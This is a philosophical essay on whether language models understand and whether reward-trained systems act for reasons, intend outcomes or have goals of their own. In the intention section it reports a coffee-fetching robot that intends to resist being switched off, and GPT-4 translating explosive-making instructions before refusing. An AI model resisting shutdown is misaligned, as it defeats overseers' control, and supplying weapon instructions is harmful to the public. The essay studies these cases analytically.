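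Unlike a thermometer, a language model can respond to its own mistakes. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) give the example of ChatGPT attributing *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell. If a user points out that Gareth Evans wrote it, ChatGPT acknowledges the error and changes its answer. This alone doesn't show that ChatGPT is answerable to the facts, because it might defer to the user just as readily when the user is wrong. One could test this by offering it false corrections, or by checking whether it looks for errors that nobody has mentioned.

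Cappelen and Dever also argue that ChatGPT aims at the truth. It learned from text by millions of people, most of whom were trying to say true things, and they think its training passed this aim on. This inference is hasty, because the training text also includes novels, jokes and lies. A system could reproduce the patterns of truthful writing without adopting the writers' purpose. There would be better grounds for saying that it aimed at truth if it persistently checked its answers against evidence and revised them.

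Haugeland would say that correcting a mistake is different from minding it. That is true, but it is not clear that understanding requires minding mistakes. A bored student may understand Pythagoras's theorem well, prove it in two ways, and not care whether her homework answer is right. Someone else may care passionately about geometry and spend years trying to trisect an arbitrary angle with ruler and compass, which is impossible.

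Haugeland could reply that the student cares about other things, and that she could hardly have learned geometry without at some point holding herself to its standards. Lemelin likewise requires only a *capacity* for responsibility, which people may seldom use. This reply plausibly describes how people come to understand things, but it doesn't show that caring is part of understanding the theorem, or that a being with a different history would need to care in order to understand it.

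The argument also leaves open whether machines must always be indifferent. Haugeland wrote only that machines "at present" had no personality and so no personal involvement. A 2023 essay in Epoché Magazine uses his work and Heidegger's to suggest that engineers might eventually make computers give a damn by making them more responsive to time and to their own limits.

### The Chinese Room and chatbot Z

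Haugeland's argument is easy to confuse with John Searle's Chinese Room. In *Minds Brains Programs* (1980), Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols, although he knows no Chinese. He receives stories and questions in Chinese, follows the instructions and sends back answers that Chinese speakers cannot tell from their own. He also answers questions about English stories, which he does understand. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the program deals only with the shapes of symbols, not their meanings.

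The man in Searle's Chinese room gives a damn about many things. He would be mortified to have a rat up his trouser leg. He would probably laugh at Haugeland's story in English, but in Chinese he wouldn't even know that it was about a rat. So caring is not enough for understanding a language. Connecting a computer's symbol for "rat" to a camera that recognised rats might go some way towards answering Searle, but Haugeland would still ask whether anything mattered to the computer.

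Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models have undermined Searle's argument. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which places "shoe" closer to "boot" than to "tree". Searle's rulebook contains no such map of meanings. Models that can process images also connect the word "apple" with apples. This is a good reply to the claim that programs contain nothing that corresponds to meaning.

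The thought experiment still applies, though, because Searle could in principle do all the model's arithmetic by hand without learning any Chinese. His critics have always replied that he is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand. Language models make this reply more believable, because the system now contains something besides the man and a list of instructions for swapping symbols.

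Nonzero also points out that Searle didn't mention consciousness in the 1980 paper, though in 2010 he described the argument as also being about consciousness. The idea that understanding involves experience needs its own defence. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is. The daughter can use the word correctly, but she hasn't had the experience. The paper also describes someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth but seems to understand this better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn.

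Neither example shows that an experience is part of understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that experiencing love might be the only way to form an adequate idea of it, in which case the understanding would lie in the idea, not in the experience. They also point out that the *feeling* of understanding is a poor guide to whether somebody understands. For example, a person can follow a lecture with ease and then be unable to explain it.

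In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) imagine a chatbot called Z to find out what people think about experience. Z only performs mathematical operations, and anyone can inspect its code. It outperforms humans on every language test anybody could devise, seemingly without experiencing anything. Goldstein and Stanovsky say that people who think Z understands have a functional notion of understanding, on which a system understands a task if it performs as well as a human expert. They say that people who disagree must think understanding also requires consciousness, since only consciousness distinguishes zombies from humans.

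That would follow if Z were a zombie in the philosophers' usual sense, a physical duplicate of a human being without experiences. But Z is a chatbot and differs from us in many other ways, such as having no body and no reputation to lose. Haugeland could deny that Z understands the story about the rat on the grounds that nothing is at stake for Z, without making any claim about consciousness. He could also deny that a conscious machine understood the story if the machine was indifferent to everything it experienced.

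### Understanding as a set of abilities

Goldstein and Stanovsky consider the objection that Z might have memorised all its answers. They reply that Z's memory would be finite, whereas people can produce endlessly many new texts, so Z would eventually fail a test. On this view, memorising answers is not enough for understanding because it doesn't carry over to new cases.

Chen and colleagues make the point with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measurements, while EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. But only EQUATION can answer when the time isn't in the table. Someone who thinks that understanding consists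 in doing well on the test will still say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better.

Some philosophers treat understanding as an ability. James Woodward stresses being able to say what would have happened if things had been different, while others emphasise inferring, predicting or explaining. Chen and colleagues contrast these views with accounts that make understanding depend on what is inside a system, such as an accurate model of the subject. The two kinds of account can be combined, and both allow a system to understand something only partly or only in some respects.

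We can apply the idea to the rat by changing the story. If the woman had been alone in a forest, she would probably have been relieved rather than sheepish when she got the rat out. If she had been wearing shorts under her jeans, the passers-by would have had less reason to applaud. A reader seems to understand the original incident if they can work out these differences and explain them, but not if they can only match "sheepishly" with the right German word.

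Even so, good performance can be misleading. Chen and colleagues describe a system that learned from taxi journeys and predicted routes well, although its predictions implied a street map with impossible roads. A language model might similarly have a distorted picture of human pride that shows only in unusual situations. That would be a reason to test it in more such situations or to examine its internal workings, but not to require that it have pride of its own.

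The ability account fits how teachers test understanding, and it explains what is wrong with rote learning. It is less clearly adequate for understanding another person. Suppose somebody can predict exactly what a grieving friend will say and do, but is completely unmoved. The friend may well complain, "You don't understand." This could mean that the person has failed to grasp something about grief, or it could be a complaint about a lack of sympathy. If the person has failed to grasp something, then perhaps one has to care about something to understand loss fully. Haugeland wanted a much broader conclusion, about any text that means anything in the familiar sense, and it doesn't follow from cases like grief.

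In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, an early defence of machine understanding, Sloman held that disputes about whether machines *really* understand are about definitions, though an ethical question remains. This is unfair to Haugeland's original argument, which implied that machines to which nothing matters would mistranslate stories. The complaint is more reasonable against a version of the argument that allows a machine to translate every story perfectly, answer every further question and still understand nothing.

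### Lists of what AI lacks

Cappelen and Dever defend the view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start by observing that it understands and answers our questions. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things has beliefs. They add that answering is an action, and that actions require intentions and goals. They deliberately leave out consciousness because they think the subject is too hard and aren't sure the word refers to a single thing.

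Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever complain that critics tend to name something AI lacks and infer that it can't think or speak. They call this the Game of Lacks and discuss eight examples, including a body, the concept of truth, the capacity for pleasure and displeasure, and wellbeing. They don't list giving a damn by name, but the argument that AI can't understand because it doesn't give a damn has the same form. In each case, they say, the critic has to show both that the thing is necessary for thought or speech and that AI really lacks it.

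One of their tests for whether something is necessary is whether all the humans who can think and speak have it. Habib's professor, who acted from duty without enthusiasm and still sometimes taught, shows that people can understand things without giving a damn if that means being enthusiastic, but not if it means care in Heidegger's sense, because doing what one ought to do is a way of caring about who one is. He had also had a lifetime of enthusiasm to learn his subject. Human cases may never settle the matter, since it is hard to find a person to whom nothing has ever mattered.

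Cappelen and Dever's other main reply reverses the critic's argument. If ChatGPT understands us, and understanding requires caring, we may conclude that ChatGPT cares. Similarly, if Smith has signed a confession to a shooting, and somebody objects that the murderer must own a gun, we may conclude that Smith owns a gun. Whether such a conclusion is reasonable depends on the evidence on each side. In Smith's case, the confession is strong evidence of guilt, and the only evidence that he has no gun might be that most people in the area don't own one.

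The evidence about language models is less one-sided. We can observe that a model gives good answers, but Haugeland would deny that we observe it understanding. Cappelen and Dever can reply that we don't ask for more than good answers before saying that other people understand. But we already have plenty of evidence that things matter to other people, so we never have to decide whether they could understand if nothing mattered to them.

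Both sides of this exchange assume that understanding requires caring, which is the least well supported of the three claims. We have good evidence that models can follow, explain and extend stories about human concerns, and much weaker evidence that anything matters to them. Haugeland's main argument that understanding requires caring was that an indifferent reader would get such stories wrong. Models get them right, so it is more reasonable to give up that requirement than to conclude that ChatGPT gives a damn or that it has understood nothing about the rat.

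## Reasons and intentions in systems that learn from reward

Haugeland complained that nothing matters to a computer. This is less obviously true of reward-trained agents, whose training scores some outcomes as better than others. That may fall well short of anything mattering to them, but it could still be enough for them to act for reasons and to intend some of what they bring about.

### Labelling pictures and playing games

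Computer scientists call any system that learns from reward an "agent", and Butlin (2022) thinks they are right to. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* compares two programs to show why. AlexNet sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigns each picture a category, and the training procedure uses the correct label to adjust the network. DQN learned from the pixels on the screen and the score to play Atari video games about as well as people do. Unlike AlexNet, it was not trained on correct answers, and each of its moves affected what appeared on the screen next.

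Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. A state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets now causes the pecking, partly because of that correlation. For Dretske, that makes the pecking an action. Butlin objects that the image classifier AlexNet would then act too, because training has linked a pattern of activity in the network to the answer "panda" on the basis of that pattern's correlation with pictures of pandas. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything, and Chai and Railton note that people don't usually count image classifiers as agents.

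According to Butlin, AlexNet is not sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. Its answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next, and its training would not take such an effect into account if there were one. In a video game, by contrast, a move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a high score later, and DQN has to learn to make such moves. Butlin therefore proposes that an agent is a system that has learned to produce outputs because they help it do well over a whole series of interactions with its environment. A program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent by this standard, because playing one machine does not change the situation it faces next.

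On Butlin's proposal, whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. Engineers could train a second network to copy DQN's moves from labelled examples, and it might play exactly as DQN does. Butlin denies that this network would be an agent, because its training ignored what the moves led to. He draws on a common view in the philosophy of biology, that a heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts that pumped. Learning also preserves what has had good effects. Butlin thinks it gave AlexNet only a function, sorting pictures, but gave DQN a goal, because DQN's learning tracked how moves contributed to reward over an entire game.

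A history like this may well explain why we can call a move in a game a success or a failure, but it is less clear that a system needs one to act for a reason. Butlin accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. But if such a replica of Ines read about the cancelled flight and went to look up the trains, it would be natural to say that the cancellation was its reason.

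### Two levers

Butlin (2023) makes a stronger claim in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. He argues that reward-trained systems can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search ahead.

Suppose a machine can pull one of two levers. The left lever opens a room containing object A, and the machine gets a reward of 10 when it picks A up on the next step. The right lever does the same for object B, with a reward of 6. Engineers usually make later rewards count for less, so suppose a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full amount. Pulling the left lever is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and pulling the right is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

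One kind of system stores a single number for each action in each situation. DQN learns such numbers by a method called Q-learning. After each action, it works out an error:

error = reward just received + 0.9 × stored value of the best next action − stored value of the action just taken

It then adjusts the stored value of that action in the direction of the error. Suppose all the values start at zero and the system corrects each one by the full error. The first time it pulls the left lever, it receives no reward and the stored values are all still zero, so the error is zero. Then it picks up A, and the stored value of doing so rises to 10. The next time it pulls the left lever, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so the lever's stored value rises to 9 as credit for A passes back to it. The right lever's value reaches 5.4 in the same way.

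A planning system keeps two records, one of where each action leads and one of how much reward each place holds. An algorithm called R-Max, for example, keeps these records in tables, adds up the reward it expects from each sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. The planner also arrives at 9 and 5.4, so it too pulls the left lever.

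Now A stops giving any reward. An engineer puts each system directly into A's room, where it picks up A and gets nothing, and then returns it to the levers. The planner needs this visit as much as the other system does. The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains that such an agent can't consult the real reward function and has to learn about it from the rewards it gets. Dickinson and Balleine's rats likewise had to taste the sugar again.

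The first system now stores a value of 0 for picking up A, but it still stores 9 for the left lever, so it pulls the left lever. The error, 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9, lowers the lever's value only after this wasted pull. The planner recalculates the values and gets 0 for the left lever and 5.4 for the right, so it switches immediately.

The fact that A is worthless is a reason against pulling the left lever. Both systems have registered this fact, but only the planner uses it to choose, because only the planner represents the lever as leading to A. The other system has the number 9 attached to the lever and no record of what the 9 was for. We can explain its wasted pull by saying that the lever used to lead to something good, but the system did not act on that consideration, just as oversleeping was not Sandis's reason for missing his lecture.

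People sometimes behave like the first system. A woman who has just changed jobs may absent-mindedly cycle to her old office on Monday morning. She knows that she works somewhere else, but her habit doesn't depend on that knowledge, and she would agree that she had no reason to go there.

The planner also fits the Humean account better. Its record of where the levers lead works like a belief, and its record of what is worth having works like a thin desire. Each can change without the other, and together they determine what the machine does. The stored 9, by contrast, combines both kinds of information in a single number.

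It can be hard to tell which kind of system one has. Engineers call a method "model-free" if it doesn't build a model of the environment, and Q-learning is the standard example. But a network trained with such a method may develop a model anyway. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a model-free system that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game often used to study planning. The researchers found representations in the network that predicted the long-term effects of its moves. When they altered these representations, the system's behaviour changed. The system also played better when it had extra time to compute, as one would expect if it were planning.

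*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies agency with the ability to model the results of different actions, which is a higher standard than Butlin's. By this standard, the system with stored values is not an agent. The standard seems too strict for agency, since it would also exclude an animal that lived entirely by learned habits, but it is a plausible requirement for acting for a reason.

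### A test for intention

If the planner pulls a lever to get A, it presumably intends to get A. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that applies to machines. An agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

Suppose a robot can open a noisy door to fetch a parcel. Having the parcel is worth 10 to the robot and opening the door costs 1, so fetching it is worth 9, while staying put is worth 0. If staying put also brought the parcel, it would be worth 10, which is at least as good as 9, so the robot intends to get the parcel. If staying put produced the noise but not the parcel, it would be worth 0, or −1 if the cost of opening the door comes from the noise. Both are much worse than 9, so the robot does not intend the noise,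 even if it predicted the noise correctly.

The definition also covers means to an end. If the door were going to open anyway, the robot could walk through without opening it and get the full reward of 10, so it intends the door to be open. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that has to fetch coffee intends to operate the espresso machine, and also to resist anyone who tries to switch the robot off before it has finished.

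Some actions have more than one purpose. Suppose there are two parcels behind the door, each worth 10, so that opening it is worth 19. Staying put would be worth only 10 if it brought one parcel, so neither parcel passes the test by itself. Staying put would be worth 20 if it brought both. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the other action at least as good, and say that the agent intends everything in that set. The agent still does not intend the noise, because the two parcels are enough without it.

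The definition matches ordinary judgements about side effects very well, but it doesn't explain what makes something an action. Davidson's climber wanted to be rid of the man on his rope, and wanting this unnerved him so much that he let go. If holding on would also have rid him of the man, it would have been just as good to him. So if we count letting go as his action, the definition implies that he intended the result. To exclude the case, we have to point out that he never decided to let go, which is the difference Davidson despaired of spelling out.

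Applying the definition requires knowing what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues also give a version based on behaviour alone, in which a tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best by its own values, whatever the tester changes, and departs from its alternative only when it has something to gain, which few real systems do reliably.

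They apply the behavioural test to systems that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In the original game the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of a system trained on this version, it carried on towards the end of the level. Although it had earned its reward by getting coins, it did not intend to get the coin. A system trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was, and stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it.

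The test is harder to apply to language models. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped hinting if the user had already said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple", which fits an intention to get the user to say "banana". But GPT-4 also translated a French text on making an explosive, and refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the text with explosives until the user named one, or that naming it changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. The test requires changing one outcome and nothing else, which is difficult because every change to a prompt also gives the model something new to respond to.

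### Rewards and goals

Training rewarded the first CoinRun system for getting coins, but it learned to run to the right. This is a problem for anyone who infers a machine's goals from its rewards. According to the reward hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising total reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this hypothesis among the assumptions that the field should reconsider.

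People evolved to like sweet things because sugar helped keep their ancestors alive, but someone who stirs an artificial sweetener into her tea is not after calories. Reward likewise helps explain a system's dispositions, but the system need not represent reward. A game-playing system will keep playing even after engineers stop its training and remove the reward.

Butlin seems open to this objection, because he explains the outputs of reward-trained systems by how they tend to increase reward. If greater reward is the CoinRun system's goal, it is strange that it runs past the coin. But Butlin's kind of goal is a standard for judging how well a system does, and the system does badly by that standard when it ignores the coin. He says explicitly that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

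We can't infer from a standard of this kind what the system was trying to do when it ran past the coin, which we need to know to identify its reasons. The objection therefore undermines a quick argument from "it learned from reward" to "it acts in order to get reward". It doesn't affect the case for saying that the lever planner acts for a reason, which rests on the records the planner uses when it chooses. It also leaves open whether a reward that a designer chose could ever give a system a goal of its own.

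### Whether a useful description is true

Until A became worthless, anyone could have predicted perfectly what both lever systems would do by assuming that they wanted A. But one of the systems had nothing inside it that corresponded to a concern for A. So describing a machine in terms of goals can be useful even if the machine doesn't have them.

List can accept this, because he treats usefulness only as evidence. The levers suggest that we can strengthen that evidence by testing whether the description still predicts what the system does in circumstances its training didn't cover, and by looking inside the system if possible. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also treats intention as something to infer from evidence. It first measures a system's influence over an outcome by how much more probable the outcome is when the system does everything possible to achieve it than when it does everything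 possible to avoid it. It then calculates an "intention quotient", which is close to 1 when the system's behaviour is strong evidence that it acted intentionally.

A sceptic may object that the planner only looks up numbers in tables. List correctly replies that a true description of a system's parts does not make a description of the whole false, but this doesn't show that the planner acts for a reason. Better evidence that it does is that it changes levers when the entry for A changes.

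### Valuing and wanting

A critic could accept all this and still say that the planner pursues A without wanting it. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, argues that research on reward helps explain what wanting and caring are. She distinguishes reward from value. Drinking coffee is rewarding for her. Grinding the beans isn't, but it has value because it leads to the coffee. In the lever example, pulling the lever has value because it leads to the reward of picking up A.

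Haas thinks that minds constantly attach reward and value to things, mostly automatically and without the person's awareness. In mammals, dopamine neurons respond when things turn out better or worse than expected, roughly like the error in Q-learning and related methods. Valuing also seems to affect what people see. If researchers show a different picture to each eye, people see the two alternately, and a picture associated with a reward tends to dominate. Haas concludes that Haugeland was basically right about giving a damn: minds care in the sense that they assess how things are going relative to their goals.

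She also points out that animals and machines get their rewards differently. A researcher chooses a machine's rewards to communicate what it should achieve. An animal receives sensations, such as the taste of an apple, rather than scores, and its own mind must somehow turn these sensations into rewards. Scientists disagree about how this happens.

If caring is only assessing outcomes in relation to a goal, both lever systems already care a little. Haugeland meant much more by caring, since he thought a being that gives a damn cares about who it is. The definition of intention does not establish this kind of caring either. When Ward and colleagues say that an outcome is good for an agent, they mean it scores highly on the agent's scale of values, which need not make the agent better off. If a planner's records gave a score of 10 to every radio that was switched on, the planner would closely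 resemble Radio Man, who has a motivating reason for what he does but, according to Smithies and Weiss, no desire to do it.

### Dung's five dimensions

There may be no single answer to whether such systems are agents. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency along five dimensions, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. The table applies his account to the two lever systems, assuming that they operate real levers without help.

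| Dimension | What it involves | Stored values | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states; at higher levels, choosing actions by the value of their outcomes | Low | High |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | Moderate | Moderate |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without human help | High, but only over levers | High, but only over levers |
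| Planning | Acting now for the sake of something later | Minimal | Greater, depending on how far it looks ahead |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | None | Disputed |

The last row marks where Dung disagrees with Butlin. Dung thinks that choosing actions by modelling their outcomes shows only a high level of goal-directedness. When you reach for a cup, your brain calculates how to move your arm using representations that you can neither reflect on nor experience, and those calculations are not your reasons for anything. Dung suggests that a system can act for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine flexibly and revise in light of evidence, and if it can consider its reasons *as* reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether less would be enough.

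The arm example is less damaging to Butlin than it looks. We say that those calculations aren't your reasons because they happen in one part of you, cut off from the rest of what you think and want. The lever planner's calculations settle everything the machine does, so they are not cut off from a larger mind in this way. Dung could answer that such a machine has no point of view, and so cannot have reasons. But if having a point of view requires reflecting on reasons, then a cat that stops stalking a pigeon because of a dog has no reason to stop either.

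Dung's condition about beliefs is more convincing. Tom's booking program could use the news of the cancellation in several ways, but the planner can use the discovery that A is worthless only to choose between levers, so it is less natural to call the discovery a reason *for the planner*. Dung thinks that some present or near-future planning systems may have beliefs they can use flexibly. He assumes that none of this requires consciousness, partly so that we can study agency without first settling which systems are conscious, but he acknowledges that the assumption could be wrong.

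## Whether a designed goal can be the system's own

The lever planner pursues object A because an engineer made A worth 10 points. If the engineer had preferred B, the planner would have pursued B just as efficiently. So someone may accept that the planner acts for a reason and still say that it only carries out the engineer's purposes. *Getting things clear* (2011), a blog post, reproduces a newspaper review in which the anthropologist Terrence Deacon says that a computer's apparent agency "is just the displaced agency of some human designer".

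### Borrowed agency

*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, develops this idea with a story. Ted, a paranoid survivalist, wants to kill anyone who enters his shack, so he uses strings and pulleys to rig a gun to fire when the door opens. Later he builds a robot, R2D3, which patrols the yard, compares faces with a list of friends and shoots anyone who isn't on it. It adds people to the list when Ted opens the door and talks to them normally. One day the usual postman is ill, and the robot kills his replacement. According to the notes, Ted should be sent to a secure psychiatric hospital, and sending the robot there would make no more sense than sending the strings and pulleys.

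The argument has three premises:

1. An agent must have original agency, meaning agency that it does not get from anyone else.
2. Anything that people design and program has only the agency it gets from them.
3. People design and program every machine, directly or through other machines.

The story gives less support than it seems to for the conclusion that no machine is an agent, because it is about whom to blame. If Ted had trained a guard dog to attack strangers and it had killed the postman, we would blame Ted rather than the dog, even though the dog attacked of its own accord.

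The notes also discuss Susan Wolf's example of an android whose operator decides its every movement. Such an android has no agency except its operator's. Tom's booking program is different, because neither Tom nor the engineers chose the train. The notes argue that when a machine surprises its designer, only the designer deserves the praise, and that if the machine learned from rewards, its agency comes from whoever gave them. But even if a chess teacher deserves credit for her pupil's brilliant move, the pupil still found it.

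Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, answers a related argument by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. She held that to intend something is to think "I shall do it", and that no program could produce this way of thinking about oneself. It requires more than thinking about someone who happens to be you. Oedipus can order a search for the killer of Laius without realising that he himself is the killer. Berkich replies that an agent can form an intention without thinking of itself as "I". On Davidson's account, it needs only a pro attitude, such as a desire, and a belief about what its action will achieve, and it can have such a belief about itself without any concept of "I". A caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would lose valuable time if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it.

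Berkich also thinks sceptics have too narrow an idea of programming. They picture something like a wind-up toy car, whose route depends on notches somebody has cut in a plastic disk. But machines can sense their surroundings, learn by trial and error, and write further programs, as if the car cut its own notches when it met an obstacle. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and compared possible routes themselves. Berkich calls this the crudest sort of intention.

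This is a good reply to the claim that designers determine everything a machine does. It doesn't show that the rovers had any goals of their own, since people on Earth chose the destination. Berkich says that, strictly speaking, programs that develop through mutation and selection have no programmer, but somebody still decided which programs counted as successful.

If a final goal that comes from someone else can't be one's own, however, some human goals fail the test too. Ines likes sugar because of natural selection, which is not an agent. But suppose she hates being late because her parents deliberately raised her to be punctual. Most people would still say that this dislike is hers, at least if she approves of it now. The sceptic therefore has to explain why engineering a goal into a system stops it from being the system's own, when raising a child to have a goal does not stop it from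 being the child's.

### Beth and the brainwashers

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) grant for the sake of argument that engineers could build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. They still think such robots might not be responsible for their actions, because of how the robots acquired these capacities.

They rely on an example from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, every day. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully for years about what matters to her, and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now loves working long hours, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, though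 they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect. If he is right, whether people govern themselves depends partly on their history.

Beth had values of her own that the brainwashers removed, but a new robot has none. Mele tries to cover this kind of case by imagining a devil who creates somebody with certain values already in place. He calls a value compelled if its owner cannot get rid of it and did not arrange to be in that position, and he thinks the devil's creature has compelled values even though the devil overrode no earlier ones. Hakli and Mäkelä say the same of robots. They think learning does not change this, because a robot needs an objective, such as a reward function, before it will do anything, including learn. Whatever it learns later develops from an attitude that others gave it and that it cannot get rid of.

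But a trained system may not pursue what its trainer rewarded. The CoinRun system, for example, ran past the coin it had been rewarded for reaching. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that the system did not choose the goal it learned and had no way to drop it. That is true, but babies don't choose hunger or an aversion to pain either, and adults can't simply drop them. Without these drives, babies would presumably learn very little. Hakli and Mäkelä can't exempt them on the grounds that evolution is not a manipulator, because they say that compulsion need not come from an agent. They insist that the *kind* of influence matters, but don't explain what makes the human kind acceptable.

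Hakli and Mäkelä's own example suggests a better test. A tyrannical soldier brings up his son to share his values, and the son becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he grows uncomfortable with the killing, questions everything he has believed, and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot changing in this way. But the son changed because something in him that his father had not removed made the killing hard to bear.

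A robot with several goals might also come to reject one of them in light of the others, even if engineers had supplied them all. If it could do this, we would have some reason to call the goals it kept its own. Later learning can therefore affect whether a goal is the system's own, but only if it affects the goals themselves. A rover that learns to avoid sand only gets better at reaching the destinations mission control chooses.

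Hakli and Mäkelä's conclusion is about moral responsibility. The brainwashed Beth still writes her papers on purpose and for reasons, and enjoys writing them. If robots are like her, their history may excuse them from blame, but they can still act intentionally.

### What a torpedo needs

Another argument starts from the difference between machines and living things. In 1952 the philosopher Hans Jonas criticised cybernetics, then a new science, which explained purposeful behaviour by feedback. A guided torpedo, for example, detects that it has drifted off course and corrects itself. If a human pilot steers the torpedo, Jonas argued, the purpose is the pilot's, and it doesn't pass to the steering device that replaces the pilot or to the torpedo as a whole. The torpedo needs nothing and gains nothing by hitting a ship, whereas an animal chases its prey because it has to eat.

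Jonas said organisms have "needful freedom": they are distinct from their surroundings and act on them, yet they must keep taking in food or energy from outside. He thought science could not explain this freedom. An observer who knew all of physics and nothing else would see particles that had temporarily come together. He thought we recognise this freedom in other creatures only because we are alive ourselves and know it from within.

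Sachs (2023), in *Naturalized Teleology*, accepts Jonas's criticism of cybernetics but thinks more recent biology can explain need without appealing to anyone's experience. Matter and energy flow through an organism, while its parts produce and maintain one another. For instance, the chemical reactions in a cell build its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that react. The torpedo's steering also involves circular causation, but it does nothing to keep the torpedo in existence.

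In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply a similar view to language models. They belong to the enactive tradition, which holds that goals arise from a body's precarious effort to keep itself going. On their account, an agent must produce and sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. What it needs to continue then makes some things good for it and others bad, and the agent itself must be the source of what it does to meet these standards. A bacterium swimming towards sugar satisfies all of these conditions. A patient being fed by a nurse does not satisfy the last one, because he gets what he needs without doing anything.

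We can set out the argument against language models as follows:

1. A system's goals are its own only if they arise from what is good or bad for the system itself.
2. Things are good or bad for a system only if it must act to stay in existence.
3. A language model does not have to do anything to stay in existence.

The first premise is about ownership, and the other two are about need. None of them is about feeling, so a bacterium could satisfy the conditions without feeling hungry. Jonas's appeal to what we know from within does concern feeling. So does Seth's view, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. But Seth's view does not imply that a thing without experiences has no needs.

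Barandiaran and Almendros are right that a model's stored numbers remain on the server whether its answers are good or terrible, and that an outside measure of error shaped those numbers. They also say that models never notice their mistakes unless prompted. That was a fair criticism in 2024, but current models often correct themselves partway through a task. Barandiaran and Almendros do accept that putting a model in a loop with memory and tools makes it more the source of its own actions.

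The second premise is the hardest to accept. A prisoner on hunger strike risks her life for a goal that is as much her own as any goal could be. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this because they think people sustain an identity as well as a body. The habits, interests and plans that make up an identity support one another, and acting on them keeps them going. One of the two identifies as a philosopher, and tries hard to write a good paper partly for that reason. The hunger striker may likewise be preserving her identity, even though she is harming her body.

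This answer makes the theory more believable but weakens the case against machines. If a network of habits can have needs of its own, a machine without a metabolism might have them too, as long as its habits would fade unless it acted on them. An ordinary language model doesn't meet that condition, since its stored numbers don't change when nobody uses it. A system that kept changing as it acted could come closer to meeting it.

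### Parts that care

Dennett spent most of his career defending the idea that minds are a kind of computer, so his support for this argument from life is unexpected. *Romantic science or something missing* (2014) quotes his review of Deacon's book *Incomplete Nature*, in which he wrote that after reading it he was "re-examining fundamental working assumptions".

In a 2013 talk at Oxford, transcribed as *If brains are computers what kind of computers are they*, Dennett still says that the brain is a computer, but a very unusual one. In an ordinary computer, a central system gives each part of a program the electricity and processing time it needs, which he compares to a planned economy. Neurons descend from single cells that survived on their own for more than a billion years, and under a microscope we can watch them reaching out for connections. Dennett thinks neurons compete with one another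 and that their cooperation is an achievement.

The forum post *Questioning Computationalism* raises the objection that programmers can simulate competition, and have done so for decades. It also describes a thought experiment by a researcher named Sahil about what a simulation might leave out. Aliens secretly scan a woman in bed and run a perfect simulation of her and her room. When the simulated woman is too hot, she opens a simulated window. But she now depends on the aliens' computer, which could overheat and stop without her suspecting that its temperature mattered. Her efforts to look after herself no longer protect what keeps her going. *Questioning Computationalism* argues that this is easy to fix, because somebody could just tell her. That seems right, but she would also need to be able to do something about the computer.

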